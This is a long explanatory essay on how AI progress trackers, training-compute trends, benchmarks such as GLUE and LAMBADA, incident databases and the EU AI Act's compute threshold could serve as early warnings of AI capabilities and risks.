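The columnist based the argument on a passage in the report about narrow systems. Someone who can read Chinese characters can probably also understand spoken Chinese, knows something about Chinese culture and might recommend a good Chinese restaurant. In 2017 each of these tasks needed a different AI system, and a small change to a task could ruin a system's performance. The columnist called such systems "one-trick ponies". As further evidence, the columnist described entering Russian text into Google Translate, setting the input language to Hmong and getting nonsense back.

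This was a fair reading of the report and a mostly accurate description of AI in 2017. Shoham himself told Stanford News that computers lacked the common sense of even a five-year-old. But the column also treated what AI could not yet do as evidence of how far away those abilities were, which the data did not support. None of the series measured how general the systems were, so the Index could not have shown whether generality was improving. Google researchers had already published the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in June 2017. A single model can now do all the tasks in the Chinese example.

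Stanford News had summarised the same report as showing dramatic growth in investment and significant technical gains. Readers could not use the data to decide which summary was better, because nobody had said in advance what level of any measure would be worrying or reassuring.

### The 2018 and 2019 editions

The 2018 edition had a steering committee of nine, including James Manyika of McKinsey's research institute and the computer scientist Barbara Grosz of Harvard. Shoham and colleagues updated the previous year's figures and tried to correct the American bias. They found that Europe produced 28% of the AI papers published in 2017 and listed in the database Scopus, China 25% and the United States 17%. They also added data on patents, a survey of companies using AI, downloads of robot software, and new benchmarks, including GLUE, a set of tests of language understanding.

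These data can show how soon activity figures rise after a breakthrough. The table starts from the 2012 ImageNet result and shows when other measures began to climb.

| Measure | Start of the rise |
|---|---|
| ImageNet winning result | 2012 |
| Papers on neural networks | About 2014 |
| Mentions of AI in technology companies' calls with investors | 2015 |
| The same in most other industries | 2016 |
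| Mentions of AI in the US Congress and the British and Canadian parliaments | 2016 |

The date for papers is rough because Shoham and colleagues compared only two periods. The number of papers on neural networks grew by 3% a year from 2010 to 2014 and by 37% a year from 2014 to 2017. Other events also attracted attention, such as AlphaGo's victory in March 2016, but growth in publishing seems to have followed the breakthrough by about two years, and politicians' attention by about four. Most of the Index's activity measures lag technical change, though they may still lead its effects on jobs or public services, which take longer to arrive.

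The counts of AI mentions in parliaments also show roughly when legislators began to take notice of AI, which matters because a warning works only if it reaches someone who can act. The counts are a poor guide to which country took more notice, since the American one covers whole events or conversations and the British one covers individual comments.

Governments then acted much as researchers had after the 2012 ImageNet result. The 2018 edition lists recent government initiatives, many of which aimed to speed up AI. The Trump administration's AI summit in May 2018 sought to maintain American leadership and remove barriers to innovation. The European Commission wanted €20 billion invested in AI research over ten years, and China aimed to lead the world by 2030. But the Obama administration's October 2016 strategy also covered AI safety, and the Commission also proposed an ethical and legal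 framework.

One new technical measure looked more promising for early warning. Shoham and colleagues tracked how long well-equipped teams took to train a network to label ImageNet photographs accurately. The time fell from about an hour in June 2017 to about four minutes in November 2018. Faster training lets researchers try more ideas and build larger systems, so training time could fall before new abilities appear. But it depends on the number and speed of chips as well as on algorithms, so a team can reduce it by buying more hardware.

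After the ImageNet competition ended, the Index switched in 2018 from scores on the secret test set to results that researchers reported on the contest's validation images, whose answers were public. Shoham and colleagues thought the series could continue "given some finessing". But researchers can tune their programs to images whose answers they know, and later reviews found many wrong labels in the validation set. The machine-translation chart also had a measurement problem, because the annual contest used new test texts each time. English-to-German scores were 3.5 times as high in 2018 as in 2008, but the editors thought the changing texts had contributed to an apparent drop in 2017. Without knowing this, someone watching for warnings could mistake the whole drop for a real decline in performance.

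The 2019 edition tracked three times as many data sets as the 2018 one, which made it much more useful as a reference. But it was also harder to know which few series to watch for early warning, because nobody ranked them by how much advance notice they might give.

### Six problems of measurement

On October 30, 2019, the AI Index brought more than 150 experts to Stanford to discuss how to measure AI. Mishra worked on the Index at Stanford, and he and two members of its steering committee wrote up the results. Mishra, Clark and Perrault (2020), in *Measurement in AI Policy*, sorted more than 40 presentations into six problems:

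1. Defining AI, since every count of papers, companies or jobs depends on the definition.
2. Measuring technical progress, when researchers drop easy benchmarks for harder ones and may tune their systems to a single data set.
3. Using records of publications to see who contributes to AI and how ideas reach practical use.
4. Measuring AI's effects on the economy, especially on jobs.
5. Measuring its effects on society, including human rights and sustainable development.
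6. Measuring the risks and threats of AI systems in use.

The sixth problem comes closest to early warning. Mishra and colleagues asked which metrics could track fake news, deepfake videos, autonomous weapons, surveillance and invasions of privacy, and how such data could help people intervene when the consequences are severe. So by the Index's fourth year its makers were asking for the missing parts of a warning system, but only as open questions. The problem's heading mentions only deployed systems, though the discussion under it also mentions potential threats. Monitoring deployed systems can limit the spread of a harm but would miss a danger that arises during development.

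The economist Susan Athey, who opened the workshop, compared the Index with the American Economic Association's principles for measuring the economy, which stress consistent and reliable figures for everyone from central bankers to investors. Her most useful idea for anyone designing a warning was that researchers who cannot wait for the outcome they care about can look for something measurable now that predicts it, known as a leading indicator. Someone testing an education programme, for example, may need one to estimate its effect on earnings ten years later. Athey also warned that improving a short-term measure can make the long-term outcome worse, so it matters which measure people use as a goal.

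Education researchers can find such predictors because many earlier students have grown up and earned wages. Nobody has a comparable set of past AI catastrophes to show which benchmark scores preceded them. An indicator for a danger that has never occurred has to rest on an argument about how the danger would develop, and that argument may be wrong.

Other speakers addressed technical progress. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, said that comparisons with human performance often underestimate people, and that systems with high scores on narrow tasks often fail when someone alters the examples slightly. An indicator based on reaching the human baseline can therefore give a warning too early. Lars Kotthoff, a computer scientist, presented a way to calculate how much each publication contributes to progress on a task, and distinguished new ideas from work that complements existing approaches.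 Detecting new ideas automatically would be useful for early warning, because a new idea comes before the systems built on it. But participants found it hard even to compare results on one benchmark, since teams prepared their data and trained their models in different ways.

### What the 2026 edition measures on safety

The Index now has a chapter on what it calls responsible AI, which includes safety. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) draws on two databases of incidents in which AI caused harm or nearly did. The AI Incident Database, which started in 2020, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Its annual count was below 100 before 2022. The other database, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone and averaged 326 a month over six months.

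The OECD's average is about 3,900 incidents a year, nearly eleven times the AI Incident Database's total for 2025. Human editors check each entry in the AI Incident Database and rely heavily on English-language media, while the OECD uses software to search news reports in many languages. A government that planned to act at 1,000 incidents a year would be far past its threshold by the OECD's count and far below it by the AI Incident Database's. Grace's survey had the same problem, as two wordings of one question gave dates decades apart.

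Both databases show a steep rise in incidents, which is good evidence that reported harm is growing but weaker evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous to use. More than half the population had adopted generative AI within three years, and more use produces more incidents even if each use is as safe as before. The totals also give a fake shopping website the same weight as a much more serious event. Incidents are recorded only after harm has happened, though a small one may give early warning of a larger one of the same kind if someone investigates it properly.

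Safety benchmarks could give earlier notice, because developers can run them before release. Stanford HAI checked whether the developers of seven leading models had reported results on nine tests of general ability and nine tests of safety and related qualities. They had reported 36 of the 63 possible results for general ability, but only five for safety. The safety list includes Cybench, a hacking test of the kind EFF lacked in 2017, but most developers did not report a result that outsiders could compare. Stanford HAI notes that companies also run internal safety tests but rarely disclose the results in a common form.

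HELM Safety, a benchmark that covers social bias, harassment and other risks, is also nearly saturated, as ImageNet was by 2017. Most models released in 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 on it, so small differences in score no longer mean much. On AILuminate, which covers 12 kinds of hazard including violent crime, several leading models earned "good" or "very good" ratings in normal use. All the models did worse when testers deliberately tried to get around their safeguards. This harder test is more relevant for warning about misuse, because a criminal would also try to get around the safeguards.

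The choice of test matters as much for hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by language models. On one leaderboard for summarising documents, the best 15 models hallucinated in 1.8% to 5.4% of cases. On AA-Omniscience, which asks 6,000 questions across subjects such as law and health, the reported hallucination rates of 26 models ran from 22% to 94%. Stanford HAI cautions that these scales are not directly comparable, so a threshold for "too many hallucinations" would need to specify the test.

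The information the AI Index depends on is also getting scarcer. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 for how much they disclose about their models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, with the largest gaps around training data, computing resources and effects after release. The early projects could rely on researchers to publish their best results, but an index built on public information now gives less assurance that nothing important is happening in private.

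### An annual report at the present pace

The first two editions appeared in November 2017 and December 2018. The latest came out on April 13, 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing the 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). By then, the events in its annual incident total were between three and a half and 15 months old, and more than nine months old on average. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has recently risen by about 14 points a year, or about 11 points in nine months, which is more than twice the gain with which Claude Fable 5.2 set the record in November 2026.

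Some of the technical data were more recent. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) compares the best American and Chinese models as of March 2026. But the next edition comes about a year later. Within three weeks of publication, the length of the longest software task that AI could usually complete had doubled. AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September, and the Index will probably not record this until spring 2027.

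The delay matters less for subjects that change slowly, such as the number of new doctorates or where patents come from. Readers who need benchmark results sooner can use Epoch AI, which supplies data to the Index and publishes its own findings throughout the year.

The editors now write with more urgency than Shoham did in 2017. They describe a growing gap between what AI can do and how prepared people are to manage it, and Stanford HAI says in its announcement that the means of governing and evaluating AI are "falling dangerously behind". Yolanda Gil and Perrault, who now chair the steering committee, add that benchmarks are saturating and that independent tests do not always confirm what developers report. These are warnings, but the 2026 edition still attaches no threshold to any of its hundreds of charts, so a reader cannot tell how far behind would be dangerous or what to do at that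 point.

The AI Index's 2026 edition puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, but notes that the Chinese figure is probably too low because it leaves out state investment funds. The 2017 edition had already listed government spending as missing data. The Vibrancy Index has become a tool for comparing 36 countries, and the obvious response for a politician whose country ranks low is to encourage more AI.

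Stanford HAI says that governments, research institutions and companies around the world rely on the report. The United Nations University, for example, has summarised the 2026 safety findings for its own readers. Its summary says hallucination rates ranged from 22% to 94% on a benchmark that tests whether models can tell knowledge from belief. Those rates come from a different benchmark, AA-Omniscience. The belief benchmark, KaBLE, measured the accuracy of 24 models. An official who relied on the summary would therefore misunderstand what the rates measure. The mistake is understandable, because the highlights at the front of the Index's own chapter put both sets of results in one paragraph without naming either test.

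## OpenAI's 2018 study of training compute

In *AI and compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated the training compute of well-known AI systems since 2012. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. It was a candidate for the kind of leading indicator that Susan Athey recommended to the AI Index's workshop seventeen months later.

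Amodei and Hernandez reasoned that AI advances through better algorithms, more data and more computation, and that computation is by far the easiest of these to measure. While AI Impacts had followed the price of computing, Amodei and Hernandez counted the operations used to train a single model. They expected this number to track the power of the best models more closely than chip speed or data centre size.

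### Two ways to count operations

When a paper described its network in enough detail, Amodei and Hernandez counted the operations directly:

operations = multiply-adds per example × 2 × 3 × number of examples × passes through the data

The 2 is there because a multiply-add is one multiplication and one addition. The 3 is there because training runs each example forwards through the network and then backwards to work out how to adjust the network, which together take about three times as many operations as the forward run alone. For AlexNet, the calculation is 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 × 1.2 million images × 90 passes, or about 4.9 × 10¹⁷ operations.

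When a paper lacked those details, they worked from the hardware:

operations = number of chips × top speed of each × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip reaches in practice, and OpenAI usually assumed 33%. AlexNet's developers trained it for five to six days on two chips, each capable of 1.58 trillion operations a second. At 33% utilisation, 5.5 days of training comes to about 5.0 × 10¹⁷ operations, almost the same as the direct count.

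Larger numbers are easier to read in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or about 10²⁰ operations. Training AlexNet took a little under 0.006 petaflop/s-days. The two methods agree less closely for some later systems, such as a Google project that used AI to design neural networks, where they gave 22 and 31 petaflop/s-days. Amodei and Hernandez aimed for estimates that were right to within a factor of two or three, and checked most of them with the people who had built the systems. Epoch AI still uses both methods and prefers counting operations, as its *Estimation* explains.

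### Reworking the doubling time

The largest system in the study was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Training it took more than 300,000 times as much computation as training AlexNet. Amodei and Hernandez fitted a line through all their systems and found that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months. Their original post gave 3.5 months, according to AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018). They put the doubling period of Moore's law, the long-run growth in the power of computer chips, at two years.

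The endpoints alone give nearly the same answer:

doubling time = months elapsed ÷ log₂(growth)

AlexNet dates from September 30, 2012 and AlphaGo Zero from October 18, 2017, which is 60.6 months later. A 300,000-fold rise takes 18.2 doublings, so the doubling time is 3.3 months. If both compute estimates were wrong by a factor of three, in opposite directions, the doubling time would still lie between 2.8 and 4.0 months.

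The result is much more sensitive to what counts as training. OpenAI put AlphaGo Zero at 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or about 1.6 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI now lists it at 6.5 × 10²⁰, about 250 times less, probably because that figure leaves out self-play. AlphaGo Zero used about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations to choose each move in its practice games and only about 10¹¹ to learn from that move, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025). With Epoch AI's figure, training compute grew about 1,400-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 5.8 months.

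The estimate for Google's translation system of September 2016 has a similar problem. OpenAI estimated that training the system took 79 petaflop/s-days, which implies a doubling time of 3.5 months since AlexNet. That estimate includes a multiplier of about 32, because Google had trained the commercial version on far more data than the version in its paper. Without the multiplier, the doubling time is about 5.4 months. Training compute rose very fast on any of these estimates, but OpenAI's figure of 3.4 months depended on a few judgements about the largest systems.

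### What OpenAI told its readers

Amodei and Hernandez wrote that, as long as the trend lasted, it was worth preparing for "systems far outside today's capabilities." They thought the trend could last several more years. Growth had come mainly from researchers paying to use more chips at once. The hardware for the largest runs had cost only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware. They called for work to address AI safety and malicious uses to begin immediately, so that policymakers would not be reacting late.

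The study backed its warning with a measured trend, which the other projects rarely did. But Amodei and Hernandez did not name a level of compute at which anyone should act. The only concrete advice in their colleagues' 2019 addendum was that governments should consider more funding for academic AI research, because some of that research was becoming expensive.

The addendum extended the record back to 1959 and the perceptron, an early neural network. Until about 2012, the computation behind well-known results had doubled roughly every two years, in line with Moore's law. AI's booms and busts in funding are barely visible in the data. The older figures are accurate only to within a factor of ten, but over half a century that is enough to show that growth sped up around 2012. AI Impacts found that this kind of change is easy to overlook, and nobody plotted the new trend until 2018, six years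 after it began.

### Why an input can lead

A developer has to buy or rent chips and run them for weeks or months before it has a model to test. Training compute therefore rises before benchmark scores do. It also has no maximum, so it cannot saturate as ImageNet scores did.

Erben and colleagues, outside experts writing for the European Commission's research centre, call training compute a leading indicator of what the most advanced models will be able to do. They cite data on 231 language models, in which larger training runs were associated with lower perplexity. They estimate that a developer knows the size of a run one to three weeks before the main training starts. Training usually takes months, so someone who learned of the plan at that point would have useful warning before the model was finished.

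Outsiders get much less notice. Amodei and Hernandez took their figures from published papers, so they could estimate AlphaGo Zero's training compute only after DeepMind had announced what the program could do. Developers have since become more secretive. Epoch AI based its figure for GPT-4 on second-hand reports, and treats such estimates as uncertain by a factor of about 31 in either direction. For some models it estimates training compute from benchmark scores, so those estimates can't be used to predict the scores.

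Even an exact compute figure is not enough to predict which abilities will appear. The largest run in OpenAI's study was AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go. The Transformer, also from 2017, took 0.089 petaflop/s-days by OpenAI's estimate, about 21,000 times less. Someone who watched only the largest runs that year would have been looking at Go, not language models. Erben and colleagues report that training compute helps predict a model's average performance over many tasks but is unreliable for any single task. A security agency worried about hacking would want to predict performance on that particular task.

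The abilities that a given amount of computation can produce also change. OpenAI's follow-up study, *AI and efficiency*, estimated that AlphaZero needed an eighth of the computation to play as well as AlphaGo Zero had a year earlier. In translation from English to French, a Transformer beat a system from three years earlier with 61 times less computation. A warning threshold based on computation may therefore be too high a few years later, because someone can build an equally capable system with less.

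### What a score leaves out

Three weeks after OpenAI's post, Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018) argued in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* that a benchmark score is misleading if nobody records the resources used to achieve it, including data, expert knowledge, software, hardware, computation, time and human help. They wrote that researchers who compete only on scores put too little effort into making systems less resource-intensive or more general. Brundage, a co-author, had run into this problem with his Atari forecasts.

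They proposed comparing systems on every dimension and keeping those that no other system beats on all of them, which economists call the Pareto front. In one example, they compared DeepMind's Go programs on playing strength, computation and human help, which they measured by the Elo rating of the players each program had learned from. The first version, AlphaGo Fan, was not on the front because AlphaGo Zero played better, needed less computation and learned from no human games. AlphaZero was not on the front either, but the paper still called it a breakthrough because it could also play chess and shogi, while the earlier programs played only Go. Anyone who tracked only the strength of Go programs would have missed this gain in generality.

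The case also shows how hard it is to account for computation. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues combined the computation used for training and for playing, while by Epoch AI's figures for training alone, AlphaGo Zero used about 1.7 times as much as AlphaGo Fan. In their second case, which covered 20 Atari systems, mostly from EFF's notebook, they found a full account of the computation for only three. EFF could not have added the missing figures to its charts, because most researchers had not published them.

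Martínez-Plumed and colleagues mention that their method could be used to warn when a powerful ability becomes possible with very few resources, since people with bad intentions could then get it too. A chart of the largest training runs would not show this, because the danger comes from a fall in the resources needed, which may happen years after the first demonstration.

### Could the trend last?

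Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for AI Impacts, worked out when the largest runs would become unaffordable. The calculation went like this:

1. A doubling time of 3.5 months means ten times as much computation roughly every year.
2. Computing gets ten times cheaper only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest run rises tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.
3. AlphaGo Zero probably cost about $10 million, including trial runs.
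4. The US government might spend up to 1% of GDP on one project, as it did on the atomic bomb. That is about $200 billion, or 20,000 times as much as AlphaGo Zero, and the trend would get there in five to six years.
5. A technology company might spend $20 billion, which the trend would reach in about 3.5 to 4.5 years.

Much cheaper specialised chips might add another three or four years, so Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to ten years. The formula in the second step mixes up years per tenfold rise with tenfold rises per year. This makes some of these dates up to six months too late but does not change the conclusion.

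Carey also asked what the trend might reach before it ended. One milestone was the computation needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years. The median estimate was about 7 million petaflop/s-days, which the trend would have reached by early 2022. In fact, xAI's Grok 4 came close in July 2025, at an estimated 5.8 million. Individual estimates of the milestone ranged from 200 petaflop/s-days, which AlphaGo Zero had already passed, to 70 trillion, too wide a range to base a threshold on.

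Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, drew the opposite lesson from OpenAI's data. If computation had been growing faster than people thought, each unit of it had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth would have to end sooner. On this reading, progress should soon slow down, at a disappointing level. Researchers in other fields usually treat fast-rising inputs this way. Drug companies, for example, worry that their research spending grows exponentially while the rate of new drugs stays the same. *On AI and Compute*, a reply to both posts, raised the possibility that AI systems would pass the brain's computing power before the trend stopped.

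Greg Brockman of OpenAI was more confident. Carey quotes him telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five years on existing hardware technology. The trend did not last that long. If it had, the largest training run in March 2023 would have used about 4,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's. Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, counted less than one doubling in the compute of the largest run between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the three years before.

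Growth in training compute slowed long before spending reached Carey's limits. GPT-3, the largest training run of 2020, probably cost between $5 million and $12 million. Carey had said that the trend might stop early, and Garfinkel was right that it was fragile, but AI progress did not slow with it. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen faster since September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering appeared, than it did before. OpenAI's data alone could not settle the argument, because both sides needed to know how much ability each extra unit of computation would bring.

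### The corrected record

For *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected data on 123 systems, whereas OpenAI had used 15 for its main trend. They thought OpenAI had found much faster growth than they did because it used a small sample and assumed a single trend. From late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, large companies began to train a few systems with far more computation than anyone else used. A line from ordinary systems in 2012 to these much larger ones in 2017 is steeper than the trend within either group. The researchers sorted systems into the two groups by judgement and said they were not confident in the distinction.

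| Study | Systems | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 addendum | Well-known results | 1959–2012 | About 2 years | 1.4× |
| OpenAI, 2018 | Largest well-known runs | 2012–2017 | 3.4 months | 11.5× |
| Lyzhov | Largest runs | 2018–2020 | Over 2 years | Under 1.4× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Ordinary-scale systems | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Large-scale systems | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3× |
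| Epoch AI | Frontier language models | 2020–2026 | 5.2 months | 5× |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on November 5, 2026, which gives an uncertainty range of four to six times a year. Over five years, growth of 11.5 times a year compounds to about 200,000-fold, while growth of five times a year compounds to about 3,000-fold. A government that had planned around the 2018 figure would have expected today's models much too early.

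The revised trend is still remarkable, because few other quantities in the economy have grown fivefold a year for six years. In *AI and Compute*, an early 2022 policy study for CSET, Lohn and Musser judged that the rate OpenAI had measured could not last long. They were right, but the slower growth of the revised trend has continued.

### Training compute as a legal threshold

Training compute is the only measure from these projects that governments have written into law as a threshold. *Article 51* of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Such a model counts as posing a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold, and must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect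 it against theft.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The law is much closer to an early-warning system than anything the trackers built, because it specifies an indicator, a threshold, an authority to notify and powers to respond.

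President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the US government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share their safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was much lower, at 10²³, to account for danger as well as size. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

The European threshold of 10²⁵ is becoming outdated. GPT-4 was the first model to pass it, in March 2023. Epoch AI's list of notable models, which ends in September 2025, has 21 above it, but only three above 10²⁶. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies. The Commission can change the threshold by itself. According to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated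 regulatory threshold a looming test*, it had still not committed to doing so in April 2026, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold. The text of the Act still gave 10²⁵ in September.

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ so that regulators could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They acknowledged that whether to raise or lower it depends on the regulator's purpose. A regulator who wants an early look at the newest models should raise it as the largest training runs grow, but one who wants to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability should lower it, because better algorithms keep reducing the computation that ability requires.

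The main objection is that the threshold measures the computation used to train a model, while the public needs to know what the model can do. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, less than half the European threshold. Erben and colleagues note that about a fifth of this computation went on further training to improve the model's reasoning, and that the improvement was disproportionately large. Models can also gain ability after release by reasoning for longer on each question, which training compute does not include. The 2026 proposal to set limits by perplexity would at least measure a result of training.

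The AI Act partly addresses this problem. The Commission can classify a model trained with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations as a systemic risk if its abilities or impact match those of models above that threshold. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. But someone has to notice those abilities first, and the threshold doesn't help with that.

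## What the trackers registered when general language models arrived

Until about 2018, researchers usually built a separate AI system for each language task and trained it on thousands of hand-labelled examples. By the middle of 2020, one model could translate, answer questions and do simple sums after seeing a handful of examples of each. This change is a good test of the tracking projects because all of them had recently finished or were still collecting data when it happened.

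### From one task to many

In October 2018 Google introduced BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words in a large body of ordinary text. Other researchers could then adapt the same model to different tasks by training it a little further on labelled examples, a step called fine-tuning. Each task still needed its own examples and its own adjusted copy of the model.

GPT-2 followed in February 2019. According to *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word in eight million web pages, then tried it on other tasks without fine-tuning. It could translate, summarise and answer questions, though much less well than specialised systems. GPT-3 came in May 2020, with nearly the same design but more than 100 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

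*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested GPT-3 with few-shot learning, in which the text the model has to continue includes worked examples of the task, typically 10 to 100. The network did not change between tasks, so the same copy could unscramble words and then answer trivia questions. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, GPT-3 scored 85 out of 100, compared with 55 for GPT-2 and 90.7 for the best fine-tuned system.

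### GLUE and SuperGLUE

Researchers led from New York University released the GLUE benchmark in May 2018 to test general language systems. It averages scores on nine tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another. The human baseline comes from *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019). For each task, the researchers trained paid workers on 20 examples, had five workers label each of up to 500 test items, and took the majority answer. The later score in the table comes from *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019).

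| Date | System | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Best at launch | 70.0 |
| June 2018 | GPT, the forerunner of GPT-2 | 72.8 |
| October 2018 | BERT | 80.2 |
| May 24, 2019 | BigBird, a variant of BERT | 83.9 |
| May 2019 | People | 87.1 |
| Early July 2019 | Best system | 88.4 |

The human baseline lasted about a month. A system passed it in June 2019, 13 months after GLUE's release, according to the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019). Extending the trend in a straight line would have predicted this fairly well. The best score had risen by 13.9 points in a year and was 3.2 points below the human baseline, so at that rate it would have reached the baseline in mid-August, about two months later than it did.

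The comparison favored the machines, because the workers saw 20 examples of each task while BERT trained on as many as 393,000. When Nangia and Bowman limited BERT to 5,000 examples per task, its score fell from 80.5 to 75.8, and with 500 it fell to 68.5. They suggested that researchers should now work on learning from smaller training sets, an advance that came with GPT-3 a year later.

Wang and colleagues replaced GLUE with SuperGLUE, a set of eight harder tasks, and expected significant progress on it to require substantial new ideas. Within five months Google's T5, a model with 11 billion parameters, scored 88.9 against a human baseline of 89.8. The AI Index had asked the public, through the forecasting site Metaculus, whether a single model would average at least 90 by May 2020. The median of 127 predictions put the chance at 90%. But the best score that month was 89.0, so the forecast's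 Brier score was 0.81, close to the worst possible score of 1.

A Microsoft model had passed the human baseline by January 2021 with a score of 89.9, but the margin of 0.1 means very little. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that such baselines are unreliable, partly because some of them rest on only 100 test items per task. One different answer on one of those tasks would move the overall human score by about an eighth of a point, more than the model's margin.

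### LAMBADA and Penn Treebank

Two of the text-prediction tests in EFF's notebook remained useful. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage, and Penn Treebank is scored by perplexity, where lower is better. GPT-2 and GPT-3 got the results below without fine-tuning on either test.

| System | LAMBADA, correct words | Penn Treebank perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Best before GPT-2 | 59.2% | 46.5 |
| GPT-2, February 2019 | 63.2% | 35.8 |
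| Microsoft's Turing-NLG, February 2020 | 68.0% | – |
| GPT-3 without examples, May 2020 | 76.2% | 20.5 |
| GPT-3 with examples, May 2020 | 86.4% | – |
| People | Over 95% | Unknown |

In early 2020, scores on LAMBADA seemed to be levelling off. Doubling the size of the best model had raised the score by only 1.5%, and some researchers concluded that building ever larger models was the wrong approach. GPT-3, which was ten times larger still, then raised the record by 18 points.

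Part of that gain came from the examples. A language model given only the passage has no indication that the next word must end the sentence, so it may predict one that merely continues it. Worked examples with a blank to fill made the format clear. They raised GPT-3's accuracy by ten points but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20.

The 18-point gain would not have passed AI Impacts' test for sudden jumps, which required at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. The record had risen by about five points in the previous year, so the gain equalled less than four years of progress. Even a perfect score would have equalled less than seven.

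GPT-3 could not be fairly scored on several other text-prediction tests. Its training data included Wikipedia, so Brown and colleagues dropped four tests based on it, along with a fifth whose text was largely in the training data. They kept Penn Treebank because it is older than the modern internet. As developers train on more of the internet, fewer tests remain that models haven't already seen, which makes trends harder to follow.

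### What GPT-3 did from a few examples

GPT-3 barely affected the SuperGLUE leaderboard. It scored 71.8, about 17 points below the record, which had risen by only 0.1 since the previous autumn. But it had seen just 32 examples of each task, while a version of BERT that trained on about 125,000 examples scored 69.0. The advance was that GPT-3 needed so few examples of each new task. A reader who looked only at the top score, and not at the resources that Martínez-Plumed and colleagues wanted recorded, would have missed GPT-3.

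Brown and colleagues also devised new tests that GPT-3 was unlikely to have seen in training. They wrote 2,000 problems in plain English for each kind of arithmetic, such as two-digit addition. With examples to follow, GPT-3 got all of the two-digit additions right, 80% of the three-digit ones and about a quarter of the four-digit ones. The next largest model in the study, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit additions and subtractions about half the time and every other kind less than 10% of the time. To check whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers, they searched its training text for the three-digit additions and found only 17 of the 2,000.

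This jump did not show up in the prediction error. Brown and colleagues trained eight models of different sizes, and the error fell along a smooth curve as computation grew, with little or no departure at GPT-3. Someone with only that curve could have forecast GPT-3's perplexity well, but not its ability to add.

GPT-3's abilities were uneven. It beat the best fine-tuned system on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, by 71.2% to 68.0%. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text, it scored 69.8, while the record was 93.0. It did no better than chance at telling whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and it could almost never recover a word spelled backwards.

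### What each project could show

The AI Index recorded the rising scores promptly. In December 2018 Shoham and colleagues named the considerable improvement in natural language as one of the year's most interesting findings. They reported that systems tested on GLUE had already closed about half the gap to human level. They also reported that the best score on the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions, had risen from 27% to 42% in seven months. By September 2019 it was 67.7%.

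The Index was slower to register generality, the ability of one system to do many tasks. GLUE measured how well one model could adapt to nine tasks, but entrants could fine-tune for each. The 2019 report's chapter on technical performance doesn't mention GPT-2, which had come out ten months earlier, although Jack Clark sat on the Index's steering committee and had co-written OpenAI's announcement. The chapter included a list of tasks on which AI had matched people, with a warning that these achievements "say nothing about the ability of the systems to generalize". GPT-2 was important because it did many things moderately well, but it didn't fit on that list, since it was below human level on every test for which OpenAI gave a human score.

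Sam Bowman, who helped create GLUE and SuperGLUE, told the Index in 2019 that researchers were solving hard tests almost as fast as they could invent them. He added that they had not solved language understanding and lacked fair ways to measure the weaknesses they could see. The next edition, the AI Index (2021), came out in March 2021, ten months after the GPT-3 paper. It described few-shot learning and noted that this ability had been mostly absent in GPT-2.

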